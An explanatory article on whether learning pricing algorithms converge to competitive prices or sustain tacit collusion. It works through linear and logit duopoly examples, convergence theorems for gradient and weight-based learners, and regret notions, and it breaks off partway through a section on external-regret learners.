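# Do learning pricing algorithms end in competition or tacit collusion, and what can an audit establish?

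## The pricing market, its benchmark prices and the learning rules

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a seller's prices, usually without a person approving each change. Some of this software follows fixed rules, and some learns by trying a price, recording the profit and adjusting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites a count of more than 130 companies selling automated pricing software by 2021.

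For a seller alone in its market, learning what price to charge is mostly a statistical problem. With two sellers, each program's sales also depend on what the other program charges, and the other program is learning too. The two prices could settle where ordinary competition would put them, or well above that level, even though neither seller asked for this and the programs never exchanged a message. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains that the second possibility troubles regulators because US law has targeted backroom deals for over a century, and here no such deal is made. A further question is whether an inspector with the price records, or even with the programs themselves, could tell competition from collusion.

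Most research on learning pricing algorithms uses simulated markets because nobody knows a real shop's costs and demand exactly. Without that knowledge, one cannot calculate the competitive price and so cannot tell whether the actual price is too high.

### Two sellers in a linear market

A small market from Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, is enough to show the problem in numbers. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Production costs nothing, so revenue and profit are the same thing. In every period both sellers name a price at the same moment, and seller 1 then sells

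q1 = 2.5 − p1 + 0.4 p2

units, where p1 is its own price and p2 its rival's. Seller 2's demand is the mirror image. If seller 1 raises its price by 1, it loses one unit of sales. If the rival raises its price by 1, seller 1 picks up 0.4 units. If both go up by 1 together, each loses 0.6, because some buyers give up on both products.

Seller 1's profit is p1 × (2.5 − p1 + 0.4 p2). Hold the rival's price still, set the derivative with respect to p1 to zero, and the best reply comes out as

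p1 = 1.25 + 0.2 p2.

At the competitive price, also called the static Nash price, each seller's price is the best reply to the other's, so neither can gain in a single period by changing its own price alone. With equal prices, p = 1.25 + 0.2p, so p = 1.5625. Each seller sells 1.5625 units and earns 2.44.

If one owner controlled both products and charged a common price p, the joint profit would be 2p × (2.5 − 0.6p). This profit peaks at the monopoly price, p = 2.5/1.2, or about 2.083. At that price, each product sells 1.25 units and earns 2.60, somewhat more than under competition.

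A price of 2.083 is not self-enforcing, because each seller can raise its own profit for a period by undercutting the other. The best reply to a rival at 2.083 is 1.25 + 0.417 = 1.667. A seller that cuts to 1.667 for one period earns 2.78, while its rival's profit drops to 2.26, less than it would have earned had both competed.

| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
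|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 2.083 | 2.083 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.78 | 2.26 |
| 1.5625 | 2.083 | 2.77 | 2.17 |

Each seller could earn more this period by undercutting any shared price above the competitive one, not just the monopoly price, because the best reply 1.25 + 0.2p is below p whenever p is above 1.5625. If the sellers could choose only between 1.5625 and 2.083, each would earn more with the lower price whatever the rival did, but both would earn less if they both chose it than if they both chose the higher one. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Wu and Zeevi point out that most of the theory of algorithmic collusion uses this simplified version.

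These calculations cover a single period, but sellers meet again the next day. A seller that cuts its price from 2.083 gains about 0.17 once, but would lose about 0.16 in every later period if its rival responded by charging the competitive price from then on. Keeping the price high can therefore be rational for a seller that puts enough weight on later profit. Tacit collusion means supra-competitive prices (prices above the competitive one) that are sustained by such responses without an agreement. The OECD's definition, quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), describes sellers as deciding independently while "recognizing their mutual interdependence".

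### Two meanings of an efficient price

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, ask when learning programs will reach an "efficient equilibrium". The word "efficient" can refer to two different prices here.

In textbook economics the efficient price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. At any higher price, some buyer goes without the product despite valuing it at more than it costs to make. The literature on learning programs instead usually defines success as reaching the static Nash price. The two prices are the same when products are identical and sellers have equal costs, because a rival can slightly undercut any price above cost and take every customer, so undercutting continues until the price equals cost. When products differ, a small price cut attracts only some of the customers, so each seller keeps a little market power and the Nash price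 stays above cost. Bichler and colleagues describe both cases in their work on online optimisation and use the Nash price as the baseline in each.

In the linear market, the efficient price is zero, the competitive (Nash) price is 1.5625 and the monopoly price is 2.083. (Wu and Zeevi allow only prices between 0.5 and 2.5, so their programs could not charge the efficient price.) When both sellers charge a price p, buyers and sellers together lose 0.6p² in value compared with pricing at cost. This loss is 2.60 at the monopoly price and 1.46 at the competitive price, so two programs that moved from the first to the second would remove only 44% of it. A proof that learning ends in "competition" therefore shows that the programs compete as well-informed human sellers would, but buyers may still pay well above what the product costs to make.

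### The logit market and the collusion index

The best-known experiments use a different market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the standard test bed. Its demand is of the logit type. Each buyer takes product 1, product 2 or neither, and the share going to seller 1 is

q1 = exp((a − p1)/μ) / [exp((a − p1)/μ) + exp((a − p2)/μ) + exp(a0/μ)].

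Here a is the quality of each product, a0 is the attraction of buying nothing (the outside option), and μ measures how different the products are. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes. The usual values are a = 2, a0 = 0 and μ = 0.25, with a marginal cost of 1.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, give the condition for the competitive price in this kind of market. With the numbers above it reads

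p = 1 + 0.25 × [1 + 1/(1 + exp((p − 2)/0.25))].

The competitive price has no simple formula, but p = 1.473 satisfies the equation. The monopoly price is about 1.925, so the markup over cost is about 47% under competition and nearly twice that under monopoly.

Sellers gain more from both colluding and cheating in this market than in the linear one. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by about half, from 0.223 to 0.338, compared with 7% in the linear market. A seller that makes the best one-period cut from the monopoly price, to about 1.66, raises its profit by 22%, compared with 7% in the linear market.

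To compare results across markets, researchers rescale prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, define the collusion index as

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A common price of 1.9 in the linear market scores 0.65. The rescaling can make a modest markup look large, or the reverse. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) has an average price of 1.6461 in the logit market, which is about 12% above the competitive price and 38% of the way to monopoly.

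Some papers put profits into the same formula in place of prices. Calvano and colleagues call the result the profit gain, and Wu and Zeevi use a version that averages profit over time. In the linear market, a common price halfway between competition and monopoly (1.823) has a collusion index of 0.5 but a profit gain of 0.75, because profit rises more slowly as the price nears the monopoly level. Readers can therefore easily go wrong when comparing papers that use different measures. Despite its name, the collusion index also does not show why a price is high. Two programs that reached 1.9 by accident would still score 0.65.

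### Four kinds of learner

A seller in a real market normally learns only the profit from the price it charged, not what other prices would have earned. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who finds out what a slot machine pays only by pulling its lever. The learners below differ in how they use this limited information to choose the next price.

Gradient learning, a form of first-order learning, moves the price a small step in whichever direction raises profit. It adds the step size times the slope of profit to the old price, and if the result falls outside the allowed range, it uses the nearest allowed price. In the linear market the slope for seller 1 is 2.5 − 2p1 + 0.4p2. With both prices at 2, the slope is −0.7, so a step size of 0.1 takes seller 1's price from 2 to 1.93. A seller that does not know its demand curve cannot compute the slope, but it can estimate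 it by charging 1.95 and 2.05 and comparing the profits, provided the rival keeps its price fixed during the test. Large steps overshoot, and small ones make learning slow.

Another family of programs works from a fixed list of prices, say 1.5, 1.6 and so on up to 2.1, and keeps a weight for each. Every period the program draws a price at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then raises the weights of prices that have earned well. The standard example is Exp3, in which the weight grows exponentially with a price's accumulated profit. Since Exp3 observes profit only for the price it drew, it divides that profit by the probability of the draw. A price that is drawn one time in ten and earns 2.5 gets a credit of 25, which makes up for the nine periods when it wasn't drawn. Other versions, for sellers who can work out what every price on the list would have earned, update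 all the weights each period.

Q-learning adds two things, a memory and a concern for later profit. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, which is whatever it conditions its price on, and a column for each price. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices that gives 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the long-run value of charging that price in that state. After each period the program updates the one entry it used:

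new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next state's row).

The learning rate α sets how fast old estimates fade, and the discount factor δ sets how much next period's value counts today. Suppose, with made-up table entries, that α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 in the linear market. Both sellers charged 2.083 last period, and the entry for cutting to 1.667 is 50. The program tries the cut and earns 2.78, but the best entry in its new row is only 49. The update moves the entry 15% of the way towards 2.78 + 0.95 × 49 = 49.33, so it falls to 49.90. A short-sighted learner would have counted the cut as a success, because no other price would have earned more in that period. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry in its current row, but occasionally explores by picking a price at random. A stateless version uses a table with a single row.

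Lastly, a seller can fit a demand curve and choose the best price on it. The program regresses its own past sales on its own past prices to get a line q = a + bp, with b negative. It then charges −a/(2b), the price that maximises revenue on that line, plus a small random change so that the next round of data contains some variation. If the rival kept its price at 1.5625, the true line would be q = 3.125 − p and the rule would correctly give 1.5625. But rivals change their prices, and the line has no term for them, so the demand model is misspecified. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined a conjecture from revenue management that such a model might still capture the effects of competition, since the data come from a competitive market. Wu and Zeevi call sellers of this kind oblivious. Their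 informed sellers include the rival's price in the regression and also need a forecast of it, but the average of its past prices is enough.

### Three explanations for a high price

The inspector might find both programs in the linear market charging 1.9 every period and earning 2.58 each. Either program could earn 2.66 in the next period by cutting its price to 1.63. Why does neither do so?

Nisan and Zerah, and Bichler and colleagues in their work on online optimisation, argue that broad classes of simple learning algorithms stop using prices that keep earning less than some alternative, and that in standard pricing markets this process ends at or close to the competitive price. On this view, a price that stays at 1.9 suggests an unusual algorithm or an unusual combination of algorithms, and there is less reason to worry about independent sellers running different ordinary learning software.

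Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in holding that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment. They stress that a high price alone does not prove such a scheme, so they would look for a threat of retaliation. On their account, Q-learning programs meet this full definition of tacit collusion because they learn by trial and error that a price cut brings retaliation, which makes holding the price at 1.9 close to the best each can do.

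The remaining explanation is that the programs make errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes short-sighted learners that explore independently but still develop linked errors in their estimates, so each program undervalues cutting its price. The demand models of Cooper and colleagues can also go wrong, because they leave out the rival. In both cases 1.9 is a supra-competitive price that no threat sustains. Whether it counts as collusion depends partly on the definition, since Bichler and colleagues apply "algorithmic collusion" to any supra-competitive outcome and Calvano and colleagues would not.

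These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because they mostly concern different programs. Whether a program remembers past prices, how much weight it gives later profit and how it explores all affect which explanation fits. Researchers do disagree directly about whether the punishments seen in Q-learning experiments are real. Bichler and colleagues see no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Calvano and colleagues chose it partly because it is popular among computer scientists, and they acknowledge that little is known about the software firms use.

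## Why gradient learning should reach the competitive price

The case that learning software ends in competition is most complete for gradient learning. In symbols, a seller's next price under this rule is

p(n+1) = p(n) + γ(n) × g(n),

where γ(n) is the step size in period n and g(n) is the seller's estimate of the slope of its own profit at current prices.

Suppose that both sellers in the linear market start at the monopoly price, use a step size of 0.1 and know their slopes exactly. Each slope is 2.5 − 1.6 × 2.083 = −0.833, so both prices fall from 2.083 to 2.00. The next step takes them to 1.93, and each later step removes 16% of the remaining distance to 1.5625. After 20 steps, both sellers charge about 1.58 and each earn 2.45 instead of 2.60. Each cut would have raised the seller's profit if the rival had kept its price unchanged. But the rule ignores the rival's simultaneous cut,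 so both sellers lose profit even though they know their own slopes exactly.

### Estimating the slope from sales

A seller that knows how its price affects its own sales can work out the slope from its sales figures. In the linear market the slope, 2.5 − 2p1 + 0.4p2, equals q1 − p1, or units sold minus price. At the monopoly price of 2.083, a seller sells 1.25 units, so the slope is 1.25 − 2.083 = −0.833. The seller doesn't need to see its rival's price, because its own sales already reflect it.

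A seller without that knowledge has to experiment. Comparing the profits from two test prices works only while the rival's price stays fixed, and a rival running the same software will keep changing its price. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) therefore studies learning methods that need no coordination between players.

One such method uses a single price per period. The seller tosses a coin and adds 0.05 to its price for heads or subtracts 0.05 for tails. To estimate the gradient, it divides the profit it earns by 0.05 and, after tails, reverses the sign. Starting from 2.083 against a rival at the same price, heads gives an estimate of 51.2 and tails gives −52.9. Neither estimate is useful on its own, but their average is −0.833. If the rival is also tossing coins, its price changes add a further error to every estimate. These errors cancel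 on average if the two coins are independent. If the coins tended to agree, they would push both sellers' estimates up. The same bias arises with demand models that leave out the rival's price.

The noise is a serious problem because, with a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 51.2 would raise the price by about 5. The seller can take much smaller steps, or test prices further from its current one, which reduces profit somewhat. It can also subtract its usual profit (here 2.604) before dividing, which makes the two estimates −0.88 and −0.78 without changing their average.

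### From noisy steps to a smooth path

Mathematicians use the ODE method to prove that such an erratic process settles. They work out where a noisy rule ends up by studying the ordinary differential equation that its average motion follows. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro set out the conditions on step sizes in 1951, Lennart Ljung connected such rules to differential equations in the 1970s, and Michel Benaïm and Vivek Borkar later generalized the argument.

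The argument treats each estimate g(n) as the true slope plus an error. The error may be large, but it must average zero whatever has happened so far, and its variance must stay below some limit σ². The seller must also shrink its steps so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit but 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.64.

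An infinite sum of steps keeps the price from stalling. With steps of 1/n², a price that follows slopes no steeper than 1 could move at most about 1.64 in total, and it might stop before reaching the competitive price. A finite sum of squared steps limits the noise. Together, the errors move the price by the sum of step × error, and the variance of that sum is at most σ² times the sum of the squared steps. Because this bound is finite, the errors after period n matter less and less as n grows.

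Now plot the prices against a clock that advances by γ(n) at each update instead of by 1. With steps of 1/n, the unit of clock time that starts at update 1,000 lasts until about update 2,718. During it the seller makes some 1,700 tiny moves whose errors nearly cancel, so the plotted path barely differs from the solution of

dp1/dt = 2.5 − 2p1 + 0.4p2 and dp2/dt = 2.5 − 2p2 + 0.4p1

with the same starting prices. The match improves the longer the sellers have been learning.

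It remains to show that every solution of this equation goes to the competitive price. A Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path, does this. In the linear market half the squared distance from the competitive price will serve:

V = ½[(p1 − 1.5625)² + (p2 − 1.5625)²].

How fast V falls depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of how each seller's slope responds to each price. Its rows here are (−2, 0.4) and (0.4, −2). The eigenvalues are −1.6 for changes that move both prices together and −2.4 for changes that move them apart, so V falls at a rate of at least 3.2V from any starting prices. When both prices exceed the competitive price by the same amount, the excess disappears more slowly than a gap between the prices would, because each seller's high price weakens the other's incentive to cut. The excess still halves every 0.43 units of clock time.

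*Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) combines these pieces in a theorem that covers many games besides pricing. The proof fixes a small tolerance and a stretch of clock time long enough for the differential equation to reduce the Lyapunov function by that tolerance, unless the function is already that small. Once learning has gone on long enough, noise adds less than the tolerance to the function over any one stretch. The reduction over each stretch therefore offsets what noise added over the previous one, and the prices stay near equilibrium from then on. Since the tolerance can be arbitrarily small, the prices converge to equilibrium with probability 1.

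This theorem proves convergence for the prices sellers actually charge. Much of the earlier work proved it only for the average of all past prices, which can look competitive while the actual prices keep swinging.

### Steps that do not shrink

Shrinking steps can make learning extremely slow. With exact slopes and steps of 0.1/n, two sellers that start at the monopoly price still charge 1.72 after 1,000 updates, whereas with a constant step of 0.1 they reach that price in seven updates. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* that constant steps are much more common in practice.

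When step sizes are constant and slope estimates are noisy, prices never settle. Lotidis and colleagues prove that if the slopes pull strongly enough towards equilibrium, play may move away repeatedly but always returns, and it spends most of its time nearby. The typical distance from equilibrium grows with the noise and with the square root of the step size. In games whose slopes pull neither towards equilibrium nor away from it, the same noise moves players further from it on average.

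In the linear market, gradient learning pulls prices strongly toward 1.5625. Suppose each slope estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each price then fluctuates around 1.5625 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and a step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.05. If the errors are normally distributed, the larger step puts a seller's price above 1.9 in about one period in forty. An inspector therefore learns little from seeing a price of 1.9 on a single day, but gradient learning of this kind could not explain that price in every period.

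Even without noise, step sizes above 0.83 keep prices in this market from settling. At a step size of 0.9, any difference between the two prices changes sign each period, so the sellers take turns charging the higher price. The difference also grows by 16% each period until the limits on prices stop it from growing.

### Which markets qualify

J. B. Rosen gave a general condition, diagonal strict concavity, in 1965. With two sellers, it holds if multiplying each seller's change in price by the change in its profit slope, then adding the two products, gives a negative number for any two different pairs of prices. Rosen proved that a game with this property has a single Nash equilibrium, and the theorem of Mertikopoulos and Zhou implies that gradient learners with suitably shrinking steps will reach it.

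Linear demand easily satisfies this condition. If a seller loses b units when it raises its own price by 1 and gains c units when its rival does so, the eigenvalues are −2b + c and −2b − c. Both are negative unless c is at least twice b, which would mean that the rival gained at least two units for every unit the seller lost by raising its price.

Strong monotonicity is a stricter version of Rosen's condition. It requires the same total to be at most −μ times the squared distance between the two pairs of prices, for some fixed positive μ. In the linear market, μ is 1.6. This margin lets researchers determine how fast learning converges and bound the fluctuations under constant steps.

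Mertikopoulos and Zhou introduced a looser condition, variational stability. It requires only that, from every pair of prices other than the equilibrium, the slopes on balance point towards the equilibrium. This is enough to make V fall, so the convergence theorem still holds, even in some games where profit is not a concave function of a player's own choice. If the condition holds only near the equilibrium, sellers that start nearby and take small enough steps still converge with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

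A different route goes through potential games, in which one function has the same slope in each player's direction as that player's own profit. The linear market is such a game, with the potential

F = 2.5(p1 + p2) − p1² − p2² + 0.4 p1p2.

Gradient learners climb F together, and they are guaranteed to converge because F is a concave potential. Joint profit is the same function with 0.8 in place of 0.4, because neither seller counts the sales that its higher price hands to the other. F peaks at 1.5625 and joint profit at 2.083, so both sellers climb the same function, but it is not the one a cartel would maximize.

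Textbook models can fail these tests. Mertikopoulos and Zhou examined a market in which firms choose quantities and differ in how strongly their output moves the price. When they drew those strengths at random, the market passed the second-derivative test for stability in only 65% to 75% of draws.

### How long convergence takes

Bichler and colleagues consider bandit feedback the realistic case for pricing software, but the proven convergence rates are slow in this setting. For strongly monotone games, Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos proved that the expected squared distance from equilibrium after T periods shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/3). *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) improved the rate to T^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general.

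At the improved rate, the distance itself shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as long. If two sellers are guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the competitive price after one month, they are guaranteed to be within 0.1 only after sixteen months. At the older rate, halving the distance takes 64 times as long. These are worst-case bounds, and a particular market may well converge faster. But because the bounds allow slow convergence, high prices in a program's first months are weak evidence of collusion.

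*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) gave the first convergence rate for the actions players actually take in games that are monotone but not strongly monotone. For strongly monotone games, it proved a rate of T^(−1/4) that holds with high probability, whereas earlier bounds held only in expectation.

### Logit demand and customers who remember prices

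Logit demand does not satisfy Rosen's condition, which implies that each seller's profit is concave in its own price. In the logit market described earlier, with the rival at the competitive price of 1.473, a seller's profit is convex in its own price above about 1.81. A price cut still raises profit there, but the profit curve flattens as the price rises, with a slope of −0.28 at a price of 1.925 and −0.07 at 2.5. A gradient learner that started far above the competitive price would therefore lower its price slowly at first.

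Guo, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand*, avoid this by using the slope of the logarithm of revenue, which is the ordinary slope divided by revenue and does not shrink toward zero as sales fall. In the logit market above, the slope of the logarithm of profit is −2.4 at a price of 1.925 and −3.3 at 2.5. A seller can compute the slope of log revenue from its own price, sales and customers' sensitivity to price, without knowing anything about its rival.

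In the market that Guo and colleagues study, customers compare each price with a reference price, a weighted average of the product's past prices, and buy less when the current price is above it. This adds a further difficulty, because demand can shift even while both sellers keep their prices fixed. The natural competitive benchmark is a pair of prices where each equals its own reference price and is the best one-period reply to the other. This benchmark is short-sighted because neither seller considers how today's price will affect tomorrow's reference price.

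Neither monotonicity nor variational stability holds in this market. Guo and colleagues nevertheless prove that prices converge to the benchmark from any starting point, as long as the steps shrink to zero and their sum is infinite. They divide the possible prices into four quadrants around the equilibrium and show that the price path must eventually come close to it, whether the path remains in one quadrant or keeps crossing between them. Once the path is close and the steps are small, a local property of logit demand keeps it there. With steps proportional to 1/t, the squared distance falls like 1/t, which is faster than the rates for learners who see only profit, but the sellers in this model have exact slopes and no noise in their sales. The result also covers only two sellers, and prices cycled in a simulation with constant steps that were too large.

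### Sellers with private costs

*Stability Beyond Minty* (Höhener and Bichler, 2026) studies a market in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. If costs were common knowledge, a seller's profit would jump as its price passed the rival's, leaving no slope to follow at that point. In the paper's model, Bayesian Bertrand competition, each seller knows only its own cost. A slightly higher price then makes losing the sale only slightly more likely, which smooths out the jump. Each seller has to learn a pricing function, which gives a price for every cost it might have. With two sellers, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer willing to pay up to 1, the equilibrium price at cost c is (1 + c)/2, so a seller with a cost of 0.4 charges 0.7.

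The usual convergence proof requires at least the Minty condition, a weak form of variational stability under which the slopes never point away from equilibrium. Höhener and Bichler prove that this condition fails here, even arbitrarily close to equilibrium. In their counterexamples, the pricing function is slightly too flat over one short range of low costs and slightly too steep over the next.

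Learning can still converge when the Minty condition fails. Suppose two quantities measure how far the sellers are from equilibrium and follow dx1/dt = −x1 + 3x2 and dx2/dt = −x2. Starting from x1 = x2 = 1, x1 at first rises faster than x2 falls, so the distance from equilibrium grows. But x2 decays to zero regardless of x1, and x1 then does too. The weighted squared distance x1² + 10x2² falls throughout, so it can be used to prove convergence here, while the unweighted squared distance cannot.

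Höhener and Bichler searched by computer for such replacement Lyapunov functions. They approximated the pricing function by two, three or four straight segments and varied the number of sellers from two to four, the cost distribution, the demand curve and the form of the gradient update, which gave 243 systems. A candidate function had to be positive everywhere except at equilibrium and fall along every permitted path, including those along the edge of the permitted region. Writing these requirements as sums of squares turned the search into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

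The solver returned a candidate function for all 243 systems, including 111 in which the researchers had verified that the Minty condition fails. For ordinary gradient steps, every candidate was quadratic, such as x1² + 10x2². An exact function with these properties would prove convergence from every starting point. But the solver works with rounded numbers, and Höhener and Bichler treat its output as candidates that need further checks. In six systems the required rate of decrease had rounded to zero, so those candidates could not establish convergence even if they passed those checks.

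The bigger limitation for a regulator is that all the sellers share a single pricing function throughout, because the method is a way of computing equilibria. The results do not cover two firms that adjust separate functions, which could diverge. The results do make it less safe to infer from a failed stability condition that learning will not reach the competitive outcome.

### What an auditor would have to check

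Besides their assumptions about demand, the theorems assume that each program sets its price from its current price and slope estimate, with no strategy that reacts to past prices. (Gradient steps can also tune strategies with memory, and those can end at other prices.) This assumption is hard to confirm from price records alone, because a gradient learner does react a little to its rival's last price, which affected its sales. In the linear market with a step size of 0.1, a rival's cut from 2.083 to 1.667 makes the seller's next price 0.017 lower than it would otherwise have been. In the records this could look like a very mild punishment, so an auditor would do better to read the code.

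The sellers' experiments must also be independent of each other. Price records are more useful for checking this, because an auditor can compare the timing and direction of the small test changes. Two sellers that bought the same software would deserve a closer look, particularly if the software ran its tests on a fixed schedule.

Finally, every seller has to be learning this way, and an auditor who sees only one firm's program cannot establish that. Suppose seller 2 has no learning software and matches seller 1's price at once. Each of seller 1's experiments then moves both prices, so its program measures a slope of 2.5 − 1.2p. At the competitive price this slope is +0.625 instead of zero, so the program raises seller 1's price until it reaches the monopoly price of 2.083.

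## Learners on a fixed list of prices: which guarantees exclude high prices

A seller that uses gradient learning needs to know how its profit changes with its price, and if it doesn't know this slope, it has to run price tests to estimate it. Programs that draw prices from a weighted list don't need the slope. Whether two such programs end at the competitive price depends on what their rules for updating the weights guarantee, and one of the best-known guarantees is too weak to ensure this.

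### How the weights move

Multiplicative weights is the version for sellers who can calculate what each listed price would have earned. Each price has a weight that starts at 1, and after each period the program multiplies it by exp(η × profit), where η is the learning rate and profit is what that price would have earned in that period.

For example, a program in the linear market chooses among three prices, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1, with η = 0.5, while its rival always charges 1.9. The prices would earn 2.66, 2.58 and 2.44 respectively. After one period, the program draws them with probabilities of 35.0%, 33.7% and 31.3%. After 100 periods, it draws 1.6 about 97% of the time and 1.9 nearly all the rest, because small differences in profit compound.

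Exp3 credits the price it draws with the profit divided by the probability of that draw, so a single lucky draw of a very rare price could outweigh everything the program had learned. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) therefore uses a version that adds some exploration. If the program picks among the three prices with equal probability in 3% of periods, each price keeps a probability of at least 1%, so no credit can exceed 100 times the profit.

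### Striking out prices that always lose

In the linear market, suppose both sellers must choose prices between 0.5 and 2.5. The best reply to a rival's price p, 1.25 + 0.2p, then lies between 1.35 and 1.75. A price of 1.75 dominates 1.9, meaning that it earns more against every price the rival could charge. Likewise, 1.35 dominates every lower price.

If both sellers drop the dominated prices, each faces a rival price between 1.35 and 1.75, and the best replies lie between 1.52 and 1.60. Another round narrows them to between 1.554 and 1.570. Each round shrinks the range to a fifth of its previous width, and the range converges on 1.5625. On a list with steps of 0.1, the process ends with two prices, 1.5 and 1.6. Both earn 2.40 against a rival at 1.5, so neither dominates the other.

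A seller would have to know the demand curves to do this on paper. Bichler and colleagues prove that a class of simple learners, called mean-based, reaches the same result without knowing them. A program is mean-based if it almost never uses a price whose average profit so far trails that of another price by more than a small margin. The average covers what the price would have earned in every past period, including periods when the program charged a different price. The margin and the permitted probability of using such a trailing price must both shrink to zero over time.

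Two mean-based programs on the 0.1 list first abandon prices of 1.2 or less and 1.9 or more, because these earn less on average than the best available price, whatever the rival does. Each program then faces a rival that nearly always charges between 1.3 and 1.8. As these new periods gradually outweigh the old ones in the averages, every price except 1.5 and 1.6 falls behind.

If all players are mean-based, the theorem guarantees that the share of periods in which they use prices that survive elimination goes to 1 over time, as does the probability that they use such prices in a given period. It allows for random noise in profits and for sellers that enter at different times. Bichler and colleagues apply it to symmetric markets with linear, logit and all-or-nothing demand (where the cheapest seller serves every buyer). In each case, the surviving prices are at or next to the competitive price.

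The theorem gives no speed of convergence, however, and the versions of Exp3 known to be mean-based explore so much for so long that Bichler and colleagues call them impractical. Most of their simulations therefore use algorithms that the theorem does not cover. They ran a faster Exp3 and three other bandit algorithms in five two-seller markets, with 21 prices, 250,000 periods and ten runs for each combination. Prices ended near the competitive level in every pairing except UCB (upper confidence bound) against itself. UCB picks the price with the highest estimated profit after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and two copies can end up synchronizing their experiments. The outcome of this pairing varied a lot between runs, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When UCB faced a different algorithm, prices were competitive or only slightly higher.

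### Two kinds of regret

The term "mean-based" describes how a program works. Computer scientists more often classify learners by how well they do in hindsight, and whether a guarantee of this kind excludes high prices depends heavily on the benchmark used.

All-or-nothing demand shows the difference best. Suppose production costs nothing and one buyer arrives each period, willing to pay up to 10. Both sellers choose from a list of four prices: 3, 4, 6 and 10. The buyer takes the lower price, and if the prices are equal, each seller has an even chance of making the sale. The competitive price is 3, where each seller earns 1.5 on average. Now suppose both sellers charge 4 in odd periods and 10 in even ones. Each earns 2 on average in odd periods and 5 in even ones, or 3.5 overall. The table shows what one seller would have earned from each price while its rival kept to the pattern.

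| Price | Profit when the rival charges 4 | Profit when the rival charges 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

External regret is the average profit that the best single price in hindsight would have earned, minus the average profit the seller actually earned. Here it is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the seller has no external regret even though the price never falls to the competitive level.

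Swap regret is how much more the seller would have earned per period, on average, if it had replaced each price it used with the best single price for the periods in which it used that price. In the odd periods, the seller could have replaced 4 with 3 and earned 3 instead of 2. In the even periods, it could have replaced 10 with 6 and earned 6 instead of 5. It would have earned 1 more in every period, so its swap regret is 1.

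The two measures disagree because the sellers' prices move together. A single fixed price cannot follow this pattern. A low price forgoes profit when the rival charges 10, and a high price sells nothing when the rival charges 4. But a seller's own price indicates whether the rival's price is high or low, and a swap uses that information.

Low swap regret rules out every pattern of this kind. When a seller charges the highest price that either seller still uses in a noticeable share of periods, the rival is at that price or below. If that price is well above the competitive one, some lower price would have earned more in those periods, so the seller has swap regret. Two sellers with vanishing swap regret must therefore stop using that price, then the next highest, and so on down the list. Hartline describes building a learner with low swap regret by running a separate copy of an ordinary learner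 for each price on the list. The copy for 10 learns from the periods in which the program charges 10, so it finds that 6 would have earned more.

Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove that the result in the example holds more widely. Under all-or-nothing demand with equal costs, two learners with vanishing external regret can sustain high prices for any demand curve that does not slope upwards. In their calculations, the most profitable such pattern gives each seller about 37% of the monopoly profit. Two learners with vanishing swap regret earn at most the profit from a price one step above cost. The most that external-regret learners can earn falls exponentially with the number of sellers, and in the calculations it was negligible with more than five.

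These results show what a guarantee permits. Someone could write a program that alternates between 4 and 10 while that is profitable and switches to multiplicative weights if regret builds up. Like Exp3, it would have vanishing external regret. Two copies of Exp3 are unlikely to settle into this alternation, though, and a mean-based program would drop 10, which has the lowest average in the table.

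### How far the weaker guarantee goes

Nisan and Zerah extend the negative result to logit demand without an outside option, where buyers always take one of the two products. With zero costs and a price sensitivity of 1, the competitive price is 2. For any target above 2, they construct a pattern in which both sellers always charge at least the target and neither has external regret. The sellers charge the target price most of the time and occasionally a far higher price, at frequencies that make the two prices contribute equally to profit.

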